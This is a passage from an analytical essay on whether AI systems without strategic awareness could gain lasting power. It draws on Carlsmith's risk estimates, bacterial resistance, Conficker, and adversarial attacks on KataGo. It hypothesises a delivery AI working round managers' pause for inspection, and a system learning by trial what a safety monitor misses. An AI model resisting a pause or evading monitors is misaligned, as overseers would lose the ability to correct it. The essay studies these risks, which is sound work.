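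*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a distinction that is useful alongside List's argument. We might call a company an agent because it is useful to interpret its behaviour that way, or because something in the company actually plays the role of beliefs and desires. The first company's minutes play the role of a belief about power, and nothing in the second company does. By the second standard, a single firm in Critch's production web could be aware of power, but the web as a whole probably couldn't, because no common procedure combines what the firms know into a decision.

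### Replacing one part at a time

Investigators can test whether a power gain required awareness in some part of a system by replacing that part with a substitute that does the same ordinary job but has no model of what power would bring. They first decide how to measure the gain, then make the replacement, run the process again and see whether the gain persists. They put the original part back before testing the next one.

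Replacing a part with an unaware substitute can mislead investigators in several ways. A substitute that does the job worse may lose the gain for that reason alone, so it has to match the original's ordinary performance. A lookup table copied from a strategic planner would preserve the planner's foresight, so investigators also need to ask who or what filled in the table. And if two parts are both aware, either may make up for the loss of the other. Replacing them one at a time could then wrongly suggest that neither matters, so investigators should also replace them together.

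Krueger and colleagues did something similar in their cooperation experiment when they replaced the outer loop, which copied the best agents, with an algorithm that adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the last few rounds. Agents still learned to cooperate for the sake of later rewards, but only when the new loop covered more than one round at a time. Neither loop contained a model of what cooperation would achieve, so with the new loop, whether agents learned to cooperate depended on how many rounds it covered.

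The same reasoning applies to the choice between policies M and N. N could already be a fixed set of weights, so replacing it with a table that puts posts in the same order would change nothing. A program that produces random rankers could then replace the training algorithm. If one in fifty of these rankers resembled N, there would be an 87% chance that a hundred of them included at least one such ranker, and it would beat M in a twelve-week test. A script that keeps whichever ranker gets more clicks could replace the engineers.

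Someone still had to choose a twelve-week test. But N comes out ahead in any test of twelve weeks or longer, so if a random number generator chose a whole number of weeks from 1 to 26, N would win in 15 of the 26 cases. N's hold on its users can therefore arise without awareness anywhere. If the owner then used that audience to promote a political candidate, replacing the owner with a fixed advertising rule would end this further use of power.

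These results suggest that searching the ranker for hidden goals would be a waste of time. The platform could instead check whether users' tastes have changed before keeping a new ranker. Changing the ranker's objective may not be enough. One proposal is to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that changing the real user doesn't increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers build that model from past clicks, as is common, the model will already reflect how people respond to recommendations. The ranker would still adapt to its influence on people.

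An AI-run research loop has more parts that could be aware. Suppose a company uses AI agents to propose and test improvements to its next model, and another AI divides the company's computing power among projects. Over six months, the share used by the loop rises from 10% to 40%. The company repeats the six months on a smaller scale, replacing one part each time, and gets these hypothetical results:

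| Part replaced | Substitute | Loop's share after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% |
| Research agents | The same agents, each shown only its own small task | 37% |
| Training during the six months | No further training | 36% |
| AI that divides the computing power | A formula that rewards measured improvement | 14% |
| Managers who approve its requests | Automatic approval | 41% |

The first substitution hides information from the agents because a language model's knowledge of power is hard to remove. The results suggest that the cause is the AI that divides the computing power, but they don't show whether it favoured the loop or was just better than the formula at spotting good projects. The company could check by hiding from that AI which proposals came from the loop. If the loop's share still reached 40%, its proposals were probably better. If the share fell to about 14%, the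 AI had been favouring the loop, and the company should take the budget away from the AI rather than retrain the research agents, which would do little good.

If the formula had produced a share of 39%, the company would have to change how it measures improvement. Redwood Research argues that AI capabilities research is easier to check than safety research, because people can run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score rises. A formula that allocates computing power according to measured improvement would keep moving it towards capabilities, even if every agent wanted only to do well on its own task. The company could reserve part of the budget for work that is hard to measure.

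If hiding information from the agents had cut the loop's share, the company could hide it permanently. Redwood Research suggests giving AI systems narrow tasks with small budgets, instead of telling them to advance AI in general, though this makes them worse at working together. The company would also have to repeat the test from time to time, since an agent's goals might change as it works.

Automatic approval barely changed the result, but it might have mattered more if the managers had been the ones pushing for more computing power. Suppose a 15% limit on the loop would have prevented the growth, and the managers had rejected it because they expected the loop to give them an advantage over competitors. The awareness would then lie in the company, and laws or contracts could target the company directly. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that an organisation can have a responsibility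 that isn't reducible to that of its members. A court that accepted this could hold a company liable even if, as on the three-person board, no director had supported the plan.

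## Testing whether unaware power-seeking survives human opposition

Making a company pay for a gain in power, or retraining a ranker, is useful only if the gain then goes away. In most of the cases so far nobody resisted, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if people did. Carlsmith argues that people would usually win against a system without strategic awareness.

### The argument from containment

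In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking agents with ordinary technological disasters. Plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns can do enormous damage, but nuclear contamination, though it spreads and is hard to clean up, does nothing to thwart the people cleaning it up. An agent that wanted power and understood people would work against them. AI systems that don't seek power can also cause a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people move to take it away. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

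In a footnote, he says pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imaginary tiny machines that copy themselves without limit) are a closer analogy than contamination, because all are optimised for copying themselves. He adds that they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

The footnote covers the difficult cases. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that don't try to keep power, but selection can make a system hard to dislodge without any effort on its part. Bacteria, for example, can evolve resistance to a drug without aiming to survive it. People have fought such opponents for decades, and there are good records of the results.

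### Bacteria, influenza and a computer worm

Antibiotics kill the bacteria that are vulnerable to them. Bacteria that happen to carry a protective gene survive and multiply, and they can pass the gene to other bacteria. The bacteria do this without foresight. People help resistant strains spread by using antibiotics, including when patients don't need them, and by carrying the bacteria through hospitals and on their travels.

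*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimated deaths linked to resistant infections in 204 countries and territories. The study's main figures, as given in *Systematic review on genomic insights into antimicrobial resistance in ESKAPE pathogens*, are 4.71 million deaths associated with resistant infections in 2021, 1.14 million of them caused by resistance itself. The forecasts for 2050 are 8.22 million and 1.91 million, respectively. These numbers come from statistical models, which had to fill in estimates for countries with no data.

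Doctors have known about antibiotic resistance since the early days of antibiotics, but knowing about it was not enough to solve it. Still, the drugs have not stopped working altogether. According to World Health Organization figures in *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*, one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to standard antibiotics. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the organisation tracks. These figures are rough, because 48% of countries didn't report and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data.

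People update flu vaccines far more often than they develop new antibiotics. In *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025*, Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tracked subclade K, a new branch of the H3N2 flu virus. None of the 91 H3N2 viruses they sequenced between March and mid-May belonged to it, but 156 of the 179 from late August to October did. That winter's vaccine used an older branch. Ferret antibodies against the egg-grown vaccine strain reacted at least 32 times more weakly to subclade K than to the vaccine strain.

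The vaccine still cut hospital visits and admissions for flu by 72–75% among children and 32–39% among adults. These figures are within the usual range, although the study covered only the first weeks after vaccination. In the United States, where 83% of the H3N2 viruses that scientists characterised were subclade K, *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* reports a 31% reduction in hospitalisations.

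Major changes of this kind appear in H3N2 every 3.3 years on average, according to *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1*. Health authorities choose new vaccine strains every year, but they must do so months before the season starts, which gives a new variant time to spread. *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K During the 2025–26 Season and Differential Humoral Responses* reports that H3N2 strains can take over within weeks when travellers carry them to new places and immunity varies across the population.

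Conficker, a worm that copied itself between Windows computers, had creators who could plan. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) recounts its history. The worm appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January. Its creators had designed it to disable Windows updates and antivirus software. Every day, infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new internet addresses. The creators needed to control only one of these, so defenders had to block them all. Companies and researchers worked together to do this, but small mistakes let the creators update some of the machines to a version that used 50,000 addresses a day.

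The defenders still cut off most of the machines, and Conficker's creators eventually abandoned it. The worm then stopped adapting, but it was still on nearly a million machines six years after the defenders had neutralised it. In a typical country, the number of infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about ten years to fall to ten thousand. In many countries, people were replacing the vulnerable versions of Windows faster than the infections were declining.

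Conficker shows that a system can last without gaining much. The worm occupied a million computers but could do almost nothing with them, because they kept requesting instructions from addresses that the defenders controlled. Its programmers made all of its adaptations to opposition, whereas bacteria and flu viruses adapted through mutation and selection.

### How fast a defence has to change

In a simple model, a defence can appear to be working when it is failing. Suppose there are a million copies of a program, and their number would grow 1.5-fold each cycle without interference. A defence removes 40% of them each cycle, so their number shrinks by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). But there are also 100 copies of a variant, and the defence catches only 20% of those, so the variant grows by 20% a cycle (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

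The variant draws level with the original when

100 × 1.2^t = 1,000,000 × 0.9^t,

which gives t = ln 10,000 / ln(1.2/0.9) ≈ 32 cycles.

| Cycle | Original | Variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| 10 | 349,000 | 620 | 349,000 |
| 20 | 122,000 | 3,800 | 125,000 |
| 30 | 42,000 | 24,000 | 66,000 |
| 40 | 15,000 | 147,000 | 162,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 910,000 | 915,000 |

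Someone watching only the total number of copies would see it fall for 30 cycles. At cycle 20 it is down 87%, and the variant makes up 3% of the remaining copies. If defenders find the variant then and start removing 40% of it too, both kinds die out. If they wait until cycle 50, they face almost as many copies as they did at the start.

New variants may keep appearing and make the defence out of date. Suppose the total number of copies grows by 20% in each cycle when the defence is out of date and shrinks by 10% in each cycle when it is up to date. Undoing one cycle of growth takes ln 1.2 / −ln 0.9 ≈ 1.7 cycles of decline, so the defence has to be up to date in about 63% of cycles to keep the number of copies from growing.

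A broader defence would avoid this race. The copies grow 1.5-fold, so removing just over a third of every variant makes them all shrink in number, even if the defence catches no variant as often as it caught the original. A similar effect may explain why the flu vaccine held up. Kirsebom and colleagues suggest that the nasal spray vaccine given to children produces a broad immune response, and that newer types of vaccine may have helped protect adults.

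In the model, a lack of foresight also slows recovery. The variant starts small, so the total takes 51 cycles to get back above a million. A system that understood the defence could change all million copies at once and grow from the first cycle. Defenders facing the unaware system have those 51 cycles to respond, if they are looking for variants.

### Exploiting a superhuman Go program

Defenders can also look for weaknesses in the system they want to stop. Modern Go programs play far better than any person but, like AlphaGo, have no model of anything beyond the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to exploit KataGo, one such program, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games against it. They play Go so badly that amateurs beat them easily (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). They won by getting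 KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which it failed to protect from capture. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

This is good evidence for Carlsmith's side. KataGo could not detect that an opponent was exploiting it, so people had to fix the weakness, which proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied a version that its developer had also trained on examples of the attack. It never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%.

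In another test, the defender and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Giving the defender far more time to search for good moves helped only partly, since another attacker still won 42% of the time. A program with a different kind of network also lost to the ring attack. To a person, the new attacks look like small variations on the old one.

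People couldn't always use this method to stop an AI system, because it requires access to the system. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and the network stayed the same while the attacker trained. People fighting a system that has spread to computers they don't control may have neither advantage.

The Go results also count against Carlsmith's side. The attackers were weak players with no broader grasp of the game, but they found the flaw in a much stronger program through trial and error. An AI monitor that a company relies on to catch misbehaviour could be beaten the way KataGo was. A system that makes thousands of attempts against the same monitor might learn what the monitor misses without knowing that it exists, much as Ofria's replicators came to pass his test. The company could make this harder by changing the monitor often and not training the system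 on whether it gets caught.

### What a capable agent must know

A habit that beats one defence may fail against another. To overcome many kinds of opposition, a single system would need to be competent at many different tasks, and a recent theorem bears on what such competence requires.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can be given many goals. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then pressing a button, or a choice between sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 50%, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

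According to the theorem, anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. A robot succeeds if it presses a red button and the door opens at most 6 times in the next 10 attempts, or if it presses a blue button and the door opens more than 6 times. Blue gives a 65% chance of success, so a competent robot presses blue. If the threshold is 7 instead of 6, red gives a 62% chance, so the robot presses red. This switch shows that it acts as if the door opens about 70% of the time.

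If the true probability of some outcome is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of depth 10 and 0.07 for goals of depth 100. Agents that can manage longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about their surroundings. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average.

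The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need not have a model. It also doesn't cover the robot vacuum cleaner or the feed rankers, because nobody can give them a wide range of goals.

Even where the theorem applies, a world model isn't the same as strategic awareness. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about its environment, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An impossibly large lookup table with an entry for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions. The environment could also be a Go board, in which case the model need not cover anything beyond the game. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several different things and that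 such a model need not capture every aspect of an environment. Strategic awareness requires an agent to model both itself and other agents. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) treats these models as separate components, and rates the first as fragmentary and the second as partial in current language-model agents.

The theorem's assumptions also fit a contest with people poorly. The theorem assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown. It also assumes the environment's rules never change, but people who adapt do change how the world responds to the agent. Including people's beliefs and plans in the description of each state would solve that problem, but the agent would then have to see all of them, because the theorem assumes it observes everything. The error bound also allows an agent to ignore rare events. If some action leads operators to cut the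 power 1% of the time, an agent competent at goals of depth 100 could treat the chance as zero.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these limits. It extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random, and it requires competence at far fewer goals. The rules must still stay fixed, and every state must remain reachable. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) exposes another limit by proving that an imperfect agent of a common kind will always do very badly at some goal if the goals can be long enough. It concludes that real agents have accurate models of some parts of their environment and can be entirely wrong about others without doing worse at their usual tasks.

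So the theorem gives Carlsmith some support. An agent that could get round many new obstacles that people put up would probably have to contain a lot of information about how people respond, and might well use it. The theorem doesn't apply to a population of simple systems that adapts through selection. For example, resistance can spread among bacteria without any one bacterium having to be competent at many goals.

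### When nobody fights back

Carlsmith's argument assumes that people try to stop the system, but many didn't try to stop the Conficker worm. Asghari and colleagues found that national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect, and suggest that some internet providers may have thought contacting customers about the neutralised worm wasn't worth the cost. Two providers that did contact them said that some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off updates for fear of losing their software. At the peak, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with low rates, other things being equal.

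Ignoring the worm had a downside, because a Conficker infection was a sign that the owner wasn't keeping the machine secure. About 15% of the internet addresses infected by a later and more dangerous criminal network also showed signs of Conficker, or 6% when the researchers compared the two day by day.

In the model, patchy participation is as bad as a weak defence. Suppose the defence removes 40% of copies wherever people use it, but only half of them do. If copies move around freely, it removes 20% overall, and the original version grows by 20% a cycle even if no variant appears. The original shrinks only if the defence removes more than one-third of all copies each cycle, so more than five in six people have to use it.

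People may have better reasons than neglect for not opposing a system. A patient who takes an antibiotic benefits now, while the resistant bacteria it promotes mostly harm others later. ChatGPT users defended GPT-4o because they liked it. Under gradual disempowerment, firms and governments would keep automating because each gained from it. Disagreement also weakens opposition if one country bans a product that its neighbour depends on.

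People who choose to keep an AI system still have control over it as long as they could remove it without too much disruption, so the important question is whether removal is becoming more disruptive. A hospital that uses an AI system to schedule operations could test this by switching it off for a day every year. If staff take two hours to get back to normal in the first year and three days in the fifth, the system has become much harder to remove, even if everyone is happy with it.

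### Who wins, and when

People have the advantage when one organisation controls every copy of a system. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT everywhere at once, which left no population in which a resistant variant could spread, and it reversed the decision only because customers objected. People also have the advantage when a system gets few attempts, since trial and error needs many failures, and when they can cut off something every variant needs, such as electricity, payment accounts or rented servers. Defenders gained control of the Conficker worm by taking over the addresses it relied on, although they never cleaned all the infected machines.

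An unaware system has the advantage when many owners run slightly different copies, little is lost when a copy fails, and defenders look for a fixed pattern or update slowly. Models with published weights come closest to this because nobody can recall the copies, but someone still has to pay for the computers they run on. If copies could earn enough to pay for their own servers, they would no longer depend on owners choosing to keep them, and the contest would be much more like the one between humans and bacteria.

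Some opponents would be harder to classify. A language-model agent might spread through habits that selection had favoured and also know enough about people to start planning once those habits failed. Defenders who expected 51 cycles of warning might then get none.

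## Putting unaware power-seeking into a risk estimate

An AI system's danger depends partly on whether it could start planning against its opponents, so an estimate of AI risk has to take some view on strategic awareness. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate covers only strategically aware systems. Someone who thinks unaware systems could also gain lasting power has to adjust that estimate, and could easily count awareness twice or leave out part of the risk.

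### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith uses the term *APS system* for an AI that is strategically aware, plans, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. His six premises cover the years up to 2070, and he gives each a probability that is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

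| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
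| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warns against relying heavily on these numbers. He got about 0.1% with low estimates for every premise and about 40% with high ones. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

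By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in premises 1 and 2 can't fully account for this, because the product of the six premises' probabilities would be only 9.9% even if both were certain. He must also have raised his probability for a later premise or given more weight to scenarios the six premises don't cover. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), about his move from a grant-making organisation to an AI company, he says he is substantially more worried about AI systems with the wrong goals than he thinks is typical at Anthropic.

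Awareness appears only in the definition of an APS system, but it affects every number in the table because each premise assumes the earlier ones. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that power-seeking by strategically aware planners would disempower humanity. Awareness also affects the reasoning behind the numbers. For example, a dangerous system could look attractive to deploy, as premise 3 requires, by pretending to be safer than it is, which takes some understanding of the people it is deceiving. Deleting "strategically aware" from premise 1 and keeping the other five numbers therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of the risk from unaware systems.

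*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum essay, groups premises 1 and 2 together as the claim that advanced AI will be agentic and strategically aware. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 48% chance that at least one of these premises is false, and his 5.1% estimate includes no risk from those futures, even though some of them contain very capable AI. In his 2021 report, the main way premise 2 could fail is that people do not need aware planners, perhaps because collections of specialised systems do the work instead. He says learning this would comfort him a good deal.

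### Adding awareness as a separate factor

Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's numbers but, when agreeing to 65% for premise 1, considered only whether people could build highly capable planners. If the reader then gives an 80% chance that such systems would be strategically aware and multiplies by 0.8, the product falls from 5.1% to 4.1%.

The reader also thinks that unaware systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe of the same kind by 2070, independently of everything else. The total is then

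1 − (1 − 0.041) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 5.1%.

The total is the same as the original estimate, but about a fifth of the risk now comes from systems that Carlsmith's premises leave out. The two changes cancel only by coincidence. If the unaware route had a 3% chance, the total would be about 7%.

If the reader's 65% already covers awareness, as Carlsmith's does, multiplying by 80% counts awareness twice and makes the 4.1% estimate one percentage point too low. To show awareness separately, the reader can split the 65% into two factors. For example, an 81% chance that people can build capable planners, times an 80% chance that these are aware, gives about 65%.

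Leaving out the unaware route makes the result a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith also calls his estimate a lower bound, partly because it omits the possibility that systems outside his definition of APS might seek power. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for all the omitted scenarios, though he calls the size of this adjustment especially unprincipled. An unaware route with a 1% chance would therefore account for at least half of that adjustment.

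The 1% may also be too high. On the reader's numbers, there is a 13% chance (65% × 20%) that people can build capable planners that lack awareness. If the whole 1% came from that case, the chance of catastrophe there would be 7.7% (1% divided by 13%), compared with 7.9% for aware planners (4.1% divided by 52%). Awareness would then make almost no difference to how dangerous a capable planner is, which conflicts with Carlsmith's view that people could usually contain an unaware system.

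The reader could still defend the 1% if most of it came from other sources, such as market selection among AI products. Market selection doesn't require any single system to be a capable planner, so it could cause harm if nobody builds such planners, or alongside aware systems if people do.

### Whether more premises mean a lower estimate

Splitting a claim into parts shouldn't change the total if the numbers are consistent. Suppose the reader's 40% for premise 5 was an average over aware and unaware systems, with 80% of the weight on the aware ones. If the reader thinks power-seeking by unaware systems would grow to the point of disempowering humanity only 5% of the time, the figure for aware systems must be 48.75%, because

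0.8 × 48.75% + 0.2 × 5% = 40%.

If nothing else differs between the two kinds, aware systems contribute 5.0 percentage points of risk and unaware ones 0.1, for the original total of 5.1%. A reader who includes the 80% factor but forgets to raise the 40% to nearly 49% gets 4.1% again, which is too low.

Critics think mistakes like this are common. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls arguments that reach a low probability by multiplying many stages the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith accepts that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out to be true, so they may judge the later ones as if the earlier ones were still in doubt. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every additional premise lowers the result. A forecaster who never goes above 90% would cut an estimate of 5.1% to 3.0% by adding five premises, even if all five were certain.

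He replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who guesses the final answer directly may also be biased, and some events do depend on many conditions.

In an appendix, Carlsmith tries to counter these biases by restating the argument in three premises:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
- It is much more difficult to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (35%).
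- The misaligned systems that people deploy disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. He also restates both versions so that each premise describes things going well, and gets about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He found comparing the versions somewhat helpful but doubts that it removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

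Carlsmith's three-premise version should have produced a higher estimate than his six-premise version. It drops the conditions about strong incentives and a trillion dollars of damage, so any scenario that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three. His figures for the shorter version are instead slightly lower, though the gap is tiny compared with his uncertainty.

Other people's estimates differ far more than Carlsmith's two versions do. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who writes the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided he had set premise 4 too low, and moved to about 4%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gives the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks 77% is a bit low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy and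 partly because catastrophe could happen in ways that don't quite fit the three premises.

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% differ mostly because they disagree about how hard it is to make capable systems safe and how badly things would go if people failed. Both results come from the same three-step argument, so the number of premises can't explain the gap. Soares also expects advanced AI sooner, but replacing Carlsmith's 65% with Soares's 85% and keeping Carlsmith's other two numbers gives only 6%.

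A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised another objection to the estimate. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 implies 95% confidence that there won't be one, and the commenter found that much confidence hard to justify, even after the extra point or two. Similarly, someone who gives unaware systems a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2070 is claiming to be 99% sure that no form of market selection, learned habit or combination of the two will cause one.

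### Whether the argument needs awareness

People who include awareness in an argument for catastrophe may think that an AI takeover requires it, or only that the most worrying cases involve it. Others think the argument works without mentioning awareness. Carlsmith's writings contain support for each of these views.

The case for necessity is clearest in Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which lists what a rational attempt at takeover requires. The AI must be able to make plans, its behaviour must come from planning, and it must carry out the plan it chooses. It must consider plans that involve taking over, and it must judge the attempt better than its best alternative. Its goals must concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to take power and then use it.

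Awareness matters mainly for the requirement that the AI consider taking over. An AI that doesn't know enough about the world to recognise a path to takeover, or the benefits of following it, can't include that path in its search. But awareness isn't sufficient. Carlsmith points out that someone fetching a coffee doesn't usually consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if they did. An AI could also overlook a plan it would have liked, just as a thief without a conscience might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour.

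However, the framework makes awareness necessary by definition. Carlsmith assumes that an AI is trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it do so. An unaware system can't make that prediction, so the definition rules out a deliberate takeover by one, though it doesn't rule out people losing control to systems that never tried to take it.

The framework also shows why aware and unaware systems would need separate probabilities. Suppose an AI values continuing its job at 100, a successful takeover at 101 and a failed one at 0. If it weighs these rationally, it will attempt a takeover only if it has more than a 99% chance of success. Better odds could therefore lead it to try, while a more attractive job or a harsher penalty for failure could deter it.

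A system that has only learned to get round obstacles doesn't estimate its odds before acting. It may try when it has a 10% chance of success, or when it has none. Threats and rewards that work by changing what it expects would have no effect, so people could influence it only by blocking or retraining it. But it would also fail often and visibly, which would warn people. Carlsmith gives the likelihood of such warnings as one reason power-seeking might never cause a trillion dollars of damage. This is a reason to expect fewer disasters from unaware systems than from aware ones that wait for good odds, provided people respond to the warnings.

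Elsewhere Carlsmith treats awareness as typical of the most worrying cases but not strictly necessary. In a 2025 essay, he makes considering "rogue" plans a condition of the most typical kind of dangerous behaviour, which leaves room for less typical kinds. In a footnote to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he adds that a takeover could begin with AI systems that only want somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. He still expects such scenarios to involve AI systems aiming directly at takeover at some point.

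If he is right, a system might need awareness only late in the process. A reader can represent this by removing awareness from premise 1 and giving premise 5 two probabilities, such as the 48.75% and 5% above. The disagreement is about premise 5 because Carlsmith's case for containment is mainly that unaware power-seeking wouldn't grow large enough to threaten everyone. The reader would also have to reconsider premises 2 to 4, because systems without awareness might be less useful, easier to make safe or less likely to do great damage.

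The argument that awareness is dispensable comes from another footnote in the 2021 report. Carlsmith credits a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano for this version, which restates instrumental convergence without mentioning planning, goals or awareness:

1. A system acts in ways that promote a certain kind of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. There is good reason to expect this behaviour to carry over to some new circumstance.
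3. In that circumstance, seeking power would promote the same kind of outcome.
4. So the system will probably seek power there.

Suppose an AI manages deliveries for a large retailer. In training it met thousands of disruptions and learned to keep parcels on time by hiring more lorries, renting more computing power and finding ways round failed approvals. Managers then decide to pause it for an inspection, which would delay deliveries. If its behaviour carries over, it will find a way round the pause as it did with other obstacles. We can predict this without knowing whether the system has any concept of a pause.

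The risk estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the behaviour will carry over to new situations, and Carlsmith raises two doubts about it. If the retailer had also penalised the system in training whenever it worked round a manager's decision, the system would have learned to keep deliveries on time without openly seeking power, and there would be less reason to expect it to resist a pause. How far training against visible power-seeking affects behaviour in new situations is an open question.

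Carlsmith also doubts whether a system could promote an outcome across so many circumstances without planning and awareness. If that ability tends to involve them, the restated argument avoids the terms but still describes systems that tend to plan and be aware. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this doubt limited support. Carlsmith is open to the restatement but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on the systems developing something like agentic planning.

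The footnote shows that someone can argue for power-seeking from evidence about behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that unaware systems could cause a catastrophe. A reader persuaded by it should replace the probability of awareness, as a factor in the risk estimate, with the probability that the behaviour carries over to high-stakes situations.

### Building the estimate

A reader who wants a single figure can get one in four steps.

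A risk estimate needs a defined event, such as AI systems permanently taking nearly all power from humans by 2070, without people having chosen this. Every route in the estimate must lead to that event by that date, so market selection that took most of a century to do its damage would add nothing to an estimate for 2070. Carlsmith leaves out cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so an estimate that includes them isn't directly comparable with his. If the estimate for one route includes his 95% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, the others need a similar factor.

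A risk estimate should list the routes by which AI systems could gain power. These could include a deliberate takeover by aware planners, a learned habit that spreads into situations the system's designers didn't expect, and market selection for products that are hard to remove. The routes can also combine.

Some catastrophes involve both unaware and aware power-seeking, and a risk estimate should count each of them only once. For example, competition could leave companies dependent on AI assistants they can't easily replace, and a strategically aware model could then use that dependence to take control. A workable rule is to count a scenario as aware if the systems gaining power were planning with a model of power when people lost their last chance to reverse the outcome. If a reader gives a 2% chance to catastrophes that begin with market selection, and half of that probability comes from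 takeovers already counted under aware planners, market selection adds only 1 percentage point to the total.

**Vary the uncertain inputs.** Suppose there is a 65% chance that people can build capable planners, aware or not. Let *a* be the chance that such planners would be aware, and *c* the chance of catastrophe if they would not. Keeping Carlsmith's other numbers for aware planners, the total is

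65% × [*a* × 7.9% + (1 − *a*) × *c*].

| Chance that capable planners are aware (*a*) | *c* = 0.5% | *c* = 2% | *c* = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 95% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

In the last column, unaware planners are as dangerous as aware ones, so the chance of awareness doesn't affect the total. In the bottom row, awareness is nearly certain, so the danger from unaware planners hardly affects the total. The choice of *c* changes the total by more than 2 points only in the top row.

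There are good reasons to think *a* is well above 50%. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith argues that awareness would be useful for many tasks people want AI to do, and that it may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not designers want it. He adds that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system from learning about its own situation. The break-in at Hugging Face is only one case, but it also makes it harder to believe half of all capable planners would lack awareness.

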